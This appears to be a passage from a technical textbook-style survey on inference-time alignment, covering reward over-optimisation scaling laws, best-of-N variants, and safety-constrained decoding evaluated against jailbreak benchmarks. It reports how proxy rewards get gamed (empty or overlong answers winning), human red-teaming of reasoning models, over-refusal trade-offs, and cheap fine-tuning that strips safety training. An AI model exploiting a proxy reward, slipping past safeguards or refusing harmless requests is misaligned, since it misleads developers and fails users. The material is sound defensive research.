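Every method so far has at least one setting that controls how hard it pushes the score up: N for best-of-N, β for reward-weighted sampling and decoding, and β and the length of training for RLHF. Pushing too hard leads to over-optimisation, and the reward model's scores can't show where to stop, because they keep rising past that point.

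### An experiment with a known true reward

Measuring true quality at every setting would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used InstructGPT's reward model, with 6 billion weights, as the "gold" standard. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels. They then optimised a GPT-3 policy against each proxy and recorded the gold score as optimisation proceeded.

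The gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that two formulas fit the curves:

```
best-of-N:                gold gain = d · (α − β · d)
reinforcement learning:   gold gain = d · (α − β · log d)
```

The constants α and β are fitted separately for each method, and this β is unrelated to RLHF's KL coefficient. For best-of-N, α is the initial rate of improvement and β measures how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that rate. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-N behaves as follows.

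| N | KL, in nats | d | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 1.05 |
| 147 | 4 | 2 | 1.20 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 1.20 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 5 | 0 |

The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), or 2.5. The curve is flat near the peak, so 147 samples give 96% of the maximum gain, with about a tenth of the samples needed to reach the maximum. The gain falls to zero at d = 5, but getting there would take an impractical 200 billion samples. With a worse proxy, the gain peaks and disappears after far fewer samples. If β is 0.4, it peaks at about 12 samples and is gone by 1,400.

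Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing data only up to N = 1,000. The formula also fit the data they later collected up to N = 60,000, which is a stronger test than fitting a curve to existing data.

The formulas describe averages over many prompts, and results on a single prompt can be erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score among 10 samples was "A sponge", which had a good gold score. With 100 samples, the top answer was about a tornado and had a far lower gold score. With 30,000, it was about a pothole and had a slightly higher gold score than the sponge.

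Larger proxies had a lower β, so more optimisation was possible before the gold score fell. More data helped too, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons didn't improve the gold score, whereas training once on four times as many improved it substantially.

### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random error in the reward can't explain the fall by itself. Suppose the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Then the expected share of any proxy gain that is real is

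```
variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of noise)
```

If the noise has half the variance of true quality, two-thirds of each gain in the proxy reward is a gain in true quality, however far the optimisation goes. The developer gets a smaller improvement than the proxy reward indicates, but further optimisation never makes true quality worse.

True reward falls only if the reward model's errors get worse among high-scoring answers. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers were always better in the training data, so the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in that data. The process reward models that gave top scores to empty replies failed in a similar way. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the β term to errors of this kind, which is consistent with β being smaller for larger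 reward models.

### The same pressure applied by training

Reinforcement learning took a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N to raise the gold score, and also to lower it through over-optimisation. Best-of-N's divergence grows only as log N. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the previous one, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates. Some of that divergence can be unrelated to the reward.

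The gain from reinforcement learning also declines more gradually after its peak. According to the formulas, best-of-N loses its whole gain at four times the KL at which that gain peaks, and reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times, whatever the values of α and β.

A KL limit that suits best-of-N therefore can't be used to decide when to stop a reinforcement learning run. The two methods looked more similar when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores. Reinforcement learning at first improved true quality less for the same rise in proxy score, but it later reached a higher peak in true quality.

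At a given divergence, raising the KL penalty increased the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. It also made the run settle earlier, much as stopping the training would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings, and they ran their other experiments with no penalty. If the result holds, a developer can get most of the benefit of tuning the KL coefficient by saving the model at regular intervals and picking the best version.

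Developers can also collect fresh comparisons during training and retrain the reward model. Under the reinforcement learning formula, splitting the same total distance d into k equal rounds adds β · d · log k to the gain. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single round peaks at a gain of 1.36, and retraining the reward model halfway through that distance would add 0.94. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption.

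### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean law for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one in which the gain depends on whichever is smaller, the KL budget or the logarithm of the data:

```
gain  ≤  σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )
```

K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, and σ is the spread of true quality among the possible answers. The share of those answers that would be relevant to a given prompt is p, a rough proxy for how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another.

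With p = 0.01 and 100,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 7.6. A KL budget of 4 nats is then the limiting factor, and the gain is at most 2.8σ. Raising the budget to 7.6 nats increases the maximum gain to 3.9σ, and raising it further adds only the risk of over-optimisation. Ten times as many comparisons would increase the maximum gain to only 4.4σ.

Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend a KL budget that grows with log(pM). Ten times as much data would raise the budget by 2.3 nats, which for best-of-N means about ten times as many samples. The exact rate is uncertain because their proof that such gains are achievable has √M where the upper limit has M. If √M is the right rate, the budget would increase by only half as much.

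The experiment resembles the original but uses newer models. A reward model with 70 billion weights supplied the gold scores, and the proxies had between 0.6 billion and 4 billion weights. For each number of comparisons M, from 600 to 300,000, the researchers recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57.1% for M itself.

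Plain log M fit almost as well, at 99.0%, and only the larger proxies gave statistically significant evidence for the square root. The fit was looser with noisy labels, a third of which differed from the gold model's ranking. The researchers added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the results don't separate the value of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts. They tested how the peak grows with data but didn't test the rule for setting the budget, and they didn't use human preferences or trained policies. The most useful finding for a developer is that returns to data diminish very quickly.

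### Is best-of-N the right rule at all?

Best-of-N always picks the answer with the highest score, and theorists disagree about whether that wastes information. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that it can. They measure success by average true reward, and the reward model's accuracy by its average squared error on the reference model's answers.

A reward model can have a small average error and still be badly wrong about a rare answer. Suppose it overrates one answer by a full point, and the reference model gives that answer once in 1,000 samples on average. If all other scores are exact, the average squared error is 0.001. Yet if the overrated answer has the highest score, best-of-N returns it whenever it is among the N samples. With N = 1,000, that happens 63% of the time.

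No selection method can avoid such losses entirely. Let C be the coverage measure from soft best-of-N, here for some better policy that serves as the standard of comparison. Huang and colleagues show that every method has cases in which it falls short of that policy by at least

```
¼ · √( C × average squared error )
```

With C = 100 and an average squared error of 0.01, the shortfall is 0.25. Best-of-N with an ideal N can match this limit if no answer is much more likely under the better policy than under the reference model. If only the average of this likelihood ratio is small, best-of-N can't always match the limit. In both cases, it gets worse when N is too large.

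Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, replaces the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of π/π_ref over the policy's answers, minus 1. An answer that the policy makes 100 times as likely counts as 100 in that average, but only as log 100, or about 4.6, in the KL divergence. The heavier penalty stops the method from giving much probability to a rare answer just because it has a high score. The method applies the penalty through rejection sampling, so it needs no training. Huang and colleagues prove that it reaches the best possible guarantee and does not deteriorate as N grows. On GSM8K, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell with more samples, while the accuracy of InferenceTimePessimism levelled off.

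Sriraman and Block are more favourable to best-of-N in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, where they prove that it is optimal up to a logarithmic factor when N is well chosen. The two results rest on different assumptions, so they don't contradict each other.

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Average true reward | Win rate against the reference model |
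| Error of the reward model | Average squared error in the score | Share of answer pairs in the wrong order |
| Best-of-N with ideal N | Can fall short of the best guarantee | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |
| Best-of-N with very large N | Over-optimises | Over-optimises |

The measure of success matters most. Win rate counts a slightly worse answer and a disastrous one as the same loss, so the rare, extreme cases behind the first result hardly affect it. Sriraman and Block argue that win rate is more natural for chat and creative writing, because reward models learn from comparisons and nobody observes a true numerical reward. They also point out that doubling every score changes the squared error but not which answer best-of-N picks. When answers are either right or wrong, win rate and average reward coincide, and both papers find tuned best-of-N optimal. Average reward is the better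 measure when one terrible answer matters more than many mediocre ones.

Their guarantee also needs a very accurate reward model. If the model puts a share ε of pairs in the wrong order, the loss from over-optimisation with N samples is at most about N · ε · log(1/ε), ignoring a constant factor. With ε = 0.001, this bound is 0.11 for 16 samples and passes 1, where it no longer rules anything out, at about 145 samples. With ε = 0.3, it passes 1 at three samples. InstructGPT's reward models disagreed with new contractors on about 30% of pairs. Some of that disagreement was noise in people's choices, but the theorem still guarantees little for reward models of that quality.

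Sriraman and Block propose a variant of best-of-N that is safe to run with large N. It draws N answers and returns one at random from the N/M with the highest scores. With N = 1,000 and M = 50, it chooses among the top 20. Drawing more samples only brings it closer to choosing at random from the top 2% of everything the reference model might write, so its guarantee doesn't weaken. The developer still has to choose M, which controls the optimisation pressure in place of N. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual choice where a decline at large N isn't a concern. They note that, in Huang and colleagues' own experiments, tuned best-of-N mostly either performed better than the chi-squared method or needed fewer samples.

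### Setting N from a few true scores

The theorems don't determine the best N, so developers have to choose it by measurement. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) shows that a simple search is enough. It proves that as N grows, the average true reward either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once, so a developer who finds a peak doesn't need to check for a higher one at a larger N.

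The HedgeTune algorithm needs a set of answers with both proxy and true scores. The true scores might come from a stronger model that is too expensive for everyday use. HedgeTune replaces each proxy score with its rank u, estimates the true reward at each rank, and solves for the N at which the average true reward stops rising.

In their toy example, true reward is proportional to u¹² · (1 − u), where u is an answer's rank under the proxy. It is highest at a rank of about 0.92 and falls to zero at the top, so the answers the proxy scores highest are worthless. Best-of-N's average true reward is as follows, on a scale where the best answer has a reward of 1.

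| N | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.27 |
| 156 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 |

The best choice is 12 or 13 samples, and at 156 the user would do as well with a single random answer.

Softening the selection is another way to hedge against an imperfect reward. Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and corrupted the proxy's scores for the top 5%. With about 50 or more samples, soft best-of-N with a tuned β yielded about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N. In other tests, some trained proxies conflicted with the true reward from the start. The best setting for those proxies was no selection at all, but a developer could not learn this from the proxy alone.

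Soft best-of-N has two settings to tune, while the researchers' alternative, Best-of-Poisson, has one. For each prompt, it draws a number from a Poisson distribution, adds one, generates that many answers and returns the one with the highest score. If ranks serve as rewards, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the RLHF optimum's at the same average reward. A developer could use it to preview how different KL coefficients would behave before starting a training run.

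### Adjusting the rule to each prompt

HedgeTune picks one setting for all prompts, although a reward model may be reliable on some and not on others. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts the rule for each prompt using that prompt's highest proxy scores. If these scores stretch far towards the maximum possible score, the method relies less on them.

It first rescales scores to run from 0 to 1, then compares the top K with the next one down:

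```
κ = average over the top K of log( (1 − next score) / (1 − score) )
a = 1 + κ / (κ + κ₀)
weight of an answer with score r = [ 1 + (a − 1) · r/β ] ^ ( 1/(a − 1) )
```

As *a* approaches 1, the weight becomes exp(r/β), which is the weight soft best-of-N uses. At *a* = 2, the weight grows only linearly with the score, as it does under the chi-squared penalty.

With K = 2 and κ₀ = 0.1, a prompt whose three highest scores are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60 has a = 1.91, and one whose three highest scores are 0.62, 0.61 and 0.60 has a = 1.28. At β = 0.1, an answer scoring 1.0 would get 1.9 times the weight of one scoring 0.5 when a = 1.91, and 5.2 times the weight when a = 1.28. Soft best-of-N would give it 148 times the weight.

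Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails with up to 1,024 samples on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and general instructions. Best-of-N and its soft version tended to lose true reward at large N. The chi-squared rule avoided this but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails generally reached a higher true reward than the chi-squared rule without declining at large N. But its estimate of κ is noisy with fewer than 50 samples, so it is of little use with 8 or 16. It also relies only on proxy scores, which aren't enough to determine whether a high score on a particular prompt is deserved. Users must also tune β, K and κ₀.

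### Combining several scorers

If different models make different mistakes, an answer that one model scores too highly may not get too high a score from the others. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) score each answer with a weighted sum of several models' scores. They fit the weights on 200 questions with known answers, so that the selected answers are right as often as possible. A weight can be negative, so the method can use even a scorer that is wrong more often than chance.

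They tested this on GSM8K with four small language models. Each model generated answers in turn, and each scored answers by the average log probability it gave their tokens. The best-of-N column shows the best result from selecting answers by any single model's score or by the plain sum of the models' scores.

| Model writing the answers | One sample | Best-of-N | Calibrated ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
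| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | 43.7% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2, 1.5 billion weights | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

The ensemble improved the three weaker models by one to four points. It made little difference for Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest of the four, perhaps because the weaker models' scores added little to its own. Calibration mattered more than the number of scorers. With all the weights set to 1, accuracy with Gemma's answers was only 55.5%, below ordinary best-of-N.

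Adding scorers helps little when they make the same mistakes. In the researchers' simplified model, four equally good scorers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are as useful as 1.6 independent ones, and no number of such scorers is more useful than two independent ones. Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to have correlated errors, so a developer gains more from adding a different kind of scorer than from adding another of the same kind. The experiments covered only mathematics and multiple-choice questions about images, where an answer key makes calibration easy.

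### Where the curves part

All of these remedies except Best-of-Tails use true scores to choose their settings, and even Best-of-Tails needs them for tuning. The most useful check is to plot the proxy's score and an independent judge's score against N, on prompts not used to train the reward model.

One large batch of answers per prompt is enough for the whole plot. If a batch of S answers is sorted from the lowest proxy score to the highest, the i-th answer is the best of N random ones with probability

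```
C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(S, N)
```

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues both use this estimator. Suppose four answers, in order of proxy score, get 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4 from the judge. The judge's expected score is 0.475 for N = 1, 0.55 for N = 2, 0.5 for N = 3 and 0.4 for N = 4. The proxy's score rises throughout, but the judge's turns after N = 2.

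The sign to stop is the judge's curve levelling off while the proxy's keeps rising. A gap between the curves is not enough, because ordinary noise makes the judge's score rise more slowly than the proxy's from the beginning, and the two may be on different scales. Because the judge's curve is usually flat near its peak, a sensible choice is the smallest N whose judge score is statistically indistinguishable from the best, which also uses less compute.

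For RLHF, the same plot has training updates on the horizontal axis, and the developer keeps the earliest saved version that scores about as well as the best. Each candidate KL coefficient needs its own curve, because different runs may peak at different proxy scores or divergences.

The judge's mistakes have to be independent of the proxy's. If the judge shares the proxy's liking for long or confident answers, both curves will rise together well past the point where people would have preferred to stop. Gao and colleagues' gold model also has this limitation, because it can't reveal errors in the human judgements it learned from. Before settling on a large N, a developer can have people compare its answers with those from a much smaller N. If they can't tell the difference, the extra samples are raising only the proxy reward.

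## Applying inference-time methods to safety

Most of the methods so far maximise a single reward. If that reward combines helpfulness and harmlessness, a very helpful answer to a dangerous request can outscore a safe one. Safety methods therefore often use two scores, a reward for helpfulness and a cost for harm, and require the cost to stay under a limit.

Rare failures also matter more in safety than in mathematics, where solving 99% of problems is a good result. If an assistant gives a harmful answer to 1% of harmful requests, and its attempts are independent, someone who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

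A model can avoid harmful answers by refusing every request, so a safety evaluation needs to report two rates. The harmful-compliance rate is the share of harmful requests the model answers, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests it refuses. When someone is trying to defeat the safeguards, the harmful-compliance rate is called the attack success rate. Few papers on inference-time safety report both rates. Lin and Zhang do so for GGRO, the gradient-based decoder described earlier, which answered fewer harmful requests than best-of-64 but refused more harmless ones.

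### Putting a price on harm

Safe-RLHF, the version of RLHF with a limit on harm, adds a constraint to the usual objective. With r for the reward, c for the cost and τ for the limit, the problem is

```
maximise    average of r(x, y)  −  β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)
subject to  average of c(x, y)  ≤  τ
```

A Lagrange multiplier, λ, turns the constraint into a price on each unit of harm. The two scores become one adjusted reward, r − λc, and the best policy is the familiar RLHF optimum with that reward:

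```
π_λ(y|x)  ∝  π_ref(y|x) · exp( (r(x, y) − λ · c(x, y)) / β )
```

The policy exceeds the limit if λ is too low and is less helpful than the limit requires if λ is too high. Suppose a borderline request has three possible answers, β is 1 and the limit on average cost is 0.1.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Cost | λ = 0 | λ = 3.17 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
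| Helps safely | 0.30 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Gives harmful details | 0.40 | 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

At λ = 3.17 the policy just meets the limit, with an average reward of 0.86. Raising λ to 5 lowers the average reward to 0.75.

Safe-RLHF finds the multiplier while it trains the policy. Chittepu and colleagues move the calculation to inference with a method called LARA:

1. The reference model writes 20 answers to each of 2,000 calibration prompts, and a reward model and a cost model score them.
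2. For a trial value of λ, the method weights each prompt's answers by exp((r − λc)/β) and computes the average cost.
3. It raises λ if that cost is above the limit and lowers it if the cost is below, halving the search range each time. This works because a higher λ never increases the average cost.
4. Best-of-N or a reward-guided decoder then uses r − λc in place of its usual reward.

They repeat the estimate on 10,000 random resamplings of the calibration data and use a value of λ near the top of the resulting range. This protects against an unlucky draw of prompts, but not against kinds of request that the calibration set doesn't contain.

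### What the calibration guarantees

Chittepu and colleagues prove that the estimated λ approaches the ideal one as the numbers of prompts and answers grow. But the constants in the theorem are very large. If rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, and both β and the highest λ considered equal 1, the theorem applies only with more than nine million answers per prompt. They used 20, so the evidence for the calibration comes from their experiments.

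They describe the method as exact for best-of-N and as a heuristic for token-by-token decoding, which can only approximate the optimum over whole answers. "Exact" is an overstatement even for best-of-N, since ordinary best-of-N and the RLHF optimum are different distributions. But the measured costs stayed within the limit. The table shows some of their results for best-of-20 on a Llama model with 3 billion weights, where lower costs are safer and can be negative.

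| Limit on average cost | Calibrated λ | Measured average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none works | – |

The penalty needed to meet the limit rises steeply as the limit approaches the safest behaviour that the reference model's answers allow. At a limit of −5.00, no penalty is large enough, because a selection rule can only return answers that the model writes.

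The constraint applies to an average over all prompts and answers, which is a weak form of safety. A model that always complied with one kind of dangerous request could still satisfy the constraint if such requests were rare enough. Very safe answers have negative costs, so they can also offset harmful ones. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that a limit on expected cost can miss rare but severe failures.

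One comparison used 1,024 prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset of answers labelled for helpfulness and harm. Best-of-20 with the calibrated λ of 0.6 was more helpful than SafeDPO (a DPO version of Safe-RLHF) and about as harmless. With λ at 0, its answers were highly harmful, and with λ at 2, they were less helpful than at 0.6 and only slightly safer. Safe-RLHF had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. These results are average scores from two judge models, and the paper doesn't report how often answers complied with harmful requests or refused harmless ones.

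GPT-4o-mini, the other judge, scored the three values of λ almost the same. Chittepu and colleagues point out that its ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised judges, so it may have been rating general quality twice. That is plausible, but the specialised judges may share the mistakes of LARA's own scorers, because they come from the research group that built BeaverTails, which supplied the scorers' training data. The ratings from GPT-4o-mini, which is less closely related to those scorers, showed little benefit from the calibration.

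### Tracking the harm in each answer

With a fixed penalty weight λ, a high reward can outweigh a violation of the safety limit. Suppose an answer's score is its reward minus λ times its cost, with λ = 0.5 and a cost limit of 10. An answer with a reward of 9 and a cost of 12 scores 3, while a harmless answer with a reward of 2 and a cost of 0 scores 2, so the harmful answer is chosen even though it exceeds the limit. A fixed weight also penalises answers that are already well within the limit.

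InferenceGuard, which Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) present in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, gives each answer its own budget instead. Leaving out a small discount factor, the rule is

```
remaining budget = previous budget − cost of the new text
score = predicted reward if the budget is above zero, otherwise a very large penalty
```

Suppose an answer starts with a budget of 10 units and its first two blocks use 3 and 4, leaving 3. The search then rejects a next block that would use 5 units, however helpful it is, but chooses between blocks that would use 1 and 2 units based on reward alone.

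The method samples 128 candidate blocks of 32 tokens at a time and keeps the best quarter. A small network uses the language model's internal state to predict the final reward and whether any budget will be left. If no candidate looks safe, the method samples again and bars the tokens that the failed candidates used at each position.

"Almost surely" in the title means with probability one. The proof assigns an infinite loss to any answer that exceeds the cost budget. A policy with any positive probability of giving such an answer would have an infinite average loss, so an optimal policy with finite average loss never gives one. The result assumes that such a policy exists and that the search finds it. It also assumes that costs are never negative, so that an answer can't regain budget it has used, although many of the average costs in the experiments are below zero. Most importantly, the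 result covers only harm that the cost model detects.

In practice, 9% of answers still exceeded the budget on Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training. Beaver-7B-v3 had already been through it.

| Model and method | Answers within budget | Average reward | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, no steering | 29.5% | 6.15 | 1.1 |
| Alpaca, best-of-500, fixed price | 52.2% | 6.04 | 145 |
| Alpaca, best-of-500, budget | 65.7% | 7.78 | 145 |
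| Alpaca, InferenceGuard | 91.0% | 6.81 | 71 |
| Beaver, no steering | 75.9% | 5.83 | 1.2 |
| Beaver, best-of-200, fixed price | 85.8% | 6.61 | 58 |
| Beaver, best-of-200, budget | 97.8% | 9.01 | 58 |
| Beaver, InferenceGuard | 100% | 10.27 | 39 |

InferenceGuard made the untrained model safer than the trained one by this measure, but took about 60 times as long per answer. Combining InferenceGuard with training worked best. Limiting each answer's harm score also worked better than applying a fixed penalty at the same number of samples, though Ji and colleagues set that penalty by hand at 5, and a calibrated penalty like LARA's might have done better. A lower average harm score doesn't always mean fewer violations. On Alpaca with 500 samples, the fixed penalty produced a lower average than the limit did (−1.27 against 0.42) but kept fewer answers within the limit.

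A major limitation of the 100% figure is that the same cost model guided the search and judged the results, so any harm the model missed isn't counted. The reward serves as a proxy for an over-refusal rate, and it does catch some bad behaviour. For example, when Ji and colleagues added the cost model to ARGS, the token-by-token decoder, 81.6% of Alpaca's answers stayed within budget, but the average reward fell to 0.19 because most answers were very short. They didn't test prompts designed to defeat safeguards, which they leave to later work.

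### Why search for safety needs a cheaper scorer

*SAFFRON-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested inference-time methods on attack benchmarks. The search methods that had helped with reasoning did worse than best-of-N. At about 90 trillion operations per answer, best-of-N reduced the attack success rate to around 50%, compared with about 70% for beam search and 80% for Monte Carlo tree search.

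Tree search scores each candidate continuation separately, whereas best-of-N scores each finished answer once. Qiu and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier with only 1 billion weights, as the scorer, but calling it thousands of times still takes a lot of computation. When they let beam search explore four continuations at each point instead of two, attack success fell from 78.1% to 56.2% and computation rose 2.6-fold. They add that safety questions have no single correct answer, so search can't rely on majority voting as it does in mathematics.

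A multifurcation reward model rates every possible next token for a partial answer in one call. If a search keeps eight partial answers and considers 20 next tokens for each, an ordinary scorer needs 160 calls to add one token, while this model needs eight. It starts from Llama Guard and is trained on 4 million scores that Llama Guard gave to the beginnings of existing conversations. Each training example shows only the token that actually came next, so the model isn't trained to score tokens missing from the data, and the search excludes them. The search also stores the computation for shared beginnings so that similar candidates don't repeat it.

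The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. Every method had about the same computation as best-of-32.

| Method | Ai2 Refusals | Harmful HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| Beam search | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-N | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| SAFFRON-1 | 17.5% | 40.9% |

The row with no added defence is the safety-tuned baseline, which shows how well Llama 3's own training resists these attacks. SAFFRON-1 more than halved the attack success rate on both benchmarks. Widening the search to 64 partial answers reduced the rate on Harmful HEx-PHI, but 33.6% of attacks still succeeded.

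Both benchmarks consist of harmful requests, so a decoder that refused everything would get a perfect score, and Qiu and colleagues give no over-refusal rate. Answers also stopped at 32 tokens, too early to show whether a reply that opens with a refusal later complies. The paper compares SAFFRON-1 with DeepAlign, a defence trained into the weights, only by the style of their refusals, so it doesn't show which is safer. About 77% of DeepAlign's answers used the same opening sentence, while SAFFRON-1's refusals were more varied and sometimes pointed the user to help, which is an advantage for a distressed user.

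### Longer reasoning as a defence

A reasoning model can also use extra computation to reason about a request before it answers. This needs no separate cost model, provided the model has learned in training what to refuse.

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how long OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned about each request, without training the models against the attacks in the study. On StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests and attacks, they combined 60 requests with 35 attacks and averaged the scores of the worst tenth of the responses to each request. This average improved almost steadily with longer reasoning.

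Forty human testers then attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning effort, without knowing which level they faced. The researchers also tried the successful prompts from each level on the other four.

At the lowest effort level, testers needed an average of 11 attempts per success, compared with about 16 at the three middle levels and nearly 23 at the highest. Prompts that had worked at other levels succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level, 30% at the next, and about 20% at the top three.

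The baseline is the same safety-trained model at its lowest effort. Raising it to the highest effort doubled the work an attacker had to do, which is useful but far from enough to stop attacks. The figures cover only harmful requests, so they don't show whether the model also refused harmless requests more often.

On Misuse Prompts, a set of harmful requests that an automated attacker could rephrase, the attacker succeeded within a few attempts however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues blame ambiguous rules. They note that many rewritten requests asked for information with legitimate uses, so answering them may not have broken OpenAI's policy even when the benchmark counted the answer as harmful. They compare the model to a judge, who can use extra time to apply a clear law better but not to fix a vague one. On tasks with clear rules, attack success usually fell towards zero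 as the model reasoned for longer.

Two follow-up papers narrow the claim. Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same benefit in smaller open models such as Qwen3, but when the attacker could see the reasoning, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra computation helps most when an attack resembles the model's training data, and therefore adds most to models that are already robust. On this account, longer reasoning increases the effect of safety training but can't replace it.

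Other methods use reasoning to change the model's weights. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, from 2024, trains a model on the text of its safety rules and rewards it for reasoning about them before it answers. STAIR, from 2025, runs a tree search over reasoning steps, scores the results for both safety and helpfulness, and trains the model on the better steps. STAIR's search resembles the inference-time methods above, but it mainly produces training data. Because both methods change the weights, their results don't isolate the effect of inference-time computation.

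### Does the model deliberate?

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) measured both kinds of error on four open reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion weights, using 2,500 harmful requests and 2,885 harmless ones. They chose difficult benchmarks because the models had little room to improve on the standard ones.

One study compared 32 answers written with reasoning and 32 written without it for each request, and recorded whether most answers in each group were refusals. The result was the same with and without reasoning for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the set of requests. Where the result changed, no model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. Reasoning made Qwen3, Olmo 3 and Phi-4 more likely to comply with both kinds, and made GPT-OSS more likely to refuse both.

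The decision seems to come early. A simple classifier, reading the model's internal state at the first token of reasoning, predicted the eventual refusal or compliance with 76% to 88% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliances). The word at that position predicted almost nothing. Ri and colleagues also cut the reasoning short, sampled eight final answers from the same beginning, and measured how far they disagreed:

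```
disagreement = 4 · q · (1 − q),   where q is the share of answers that refuse
```

An even split scores 1 and a unanimous one scores 0. With the first 20% of the reasoning in place, the average was already below 0.2, about the score of a 95-to-5 split. Reasoning traces often contained passages that appeared to weigh refusing against complying, but about 74% of these passages came after the outcome was practically settled.

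*RAPO* (2026) found that successful refusals devoted a larger share of their reasoning to safety than failed ones, and that this share fell as attacks became more complex. The paper concludes that models need to reason more about safety when requests are harder. But a model that has already decided to refuse will naturally write more about safety, so the correlation doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the refusal.

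Ri and colleagues also tested existing defences. The inference-time ones either had little effect or reduced harmful compliance but also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Defences that retrained the model pushed it further towards refusing both kinds of request. *REFLECTOR* (2026) reports better results from training. Ordinary reasoning models built on an 8-billion-weight Llama remained highly vulnerable on StrongREJECT, while training the model to reflect step by step in its answers made it much more robust and kept its accuracy on GSM8K competitive. However, GSM8K consists of arithmetic problems, which nobody expects a model to refuse, so accuracy on it is a poor check for over-refusal.

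The OpenAI and Princeton results can both be right. OpenAI compared different amounts of reasoning in its own safety-trained models and counted successful attacks. Ri and colleagues used smaller models, mainly compared reasoning with no reasoning, and counted needless refusals as well as successful attacks. An improvement on attack benchmarks could come from better judgement or from greater caution, and researchers can distinguish the two only if they also count needless refusals.

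### Protection that stays with the host

A filter or decoder outside the weights protects only the people who use it. Anyone who downloads a model can run it without the cost model, the search or the extra reasoning. Qiu and colleagues say that their method applies only to closed models. Wu and Xiang found that the benefit of longer thinking depended on hiding the reasoning from attackers, which only the company running the model can do.

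Safety training is part of a model's weights, so it protects a model that others will run better than an external filter does. However, Qiu and colleagues cite an experiment in which $0.20 worth of fine-tuning undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, so someone who wants a harmful model can remove either kind of protection. The difference matters most for ordinary users of a downloaded model, who keep the trained behaviour automatically but lose the external filter without noticing.

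Because inference-time methods leave the weights unchanged, a company that serves its own model can correct a mistake the same day. If LARA's limit proves too loose, the developer can set a lower one and search for a new λ using answers that the models have already scored. Chittepu and colleagues ran all 10,000 resamplings in about two minutes. If the model starts refusing harmless requests, the developer can undo the change as quickly, whereas reversing a training run means going back to older weights and losing whatever else that run improved.

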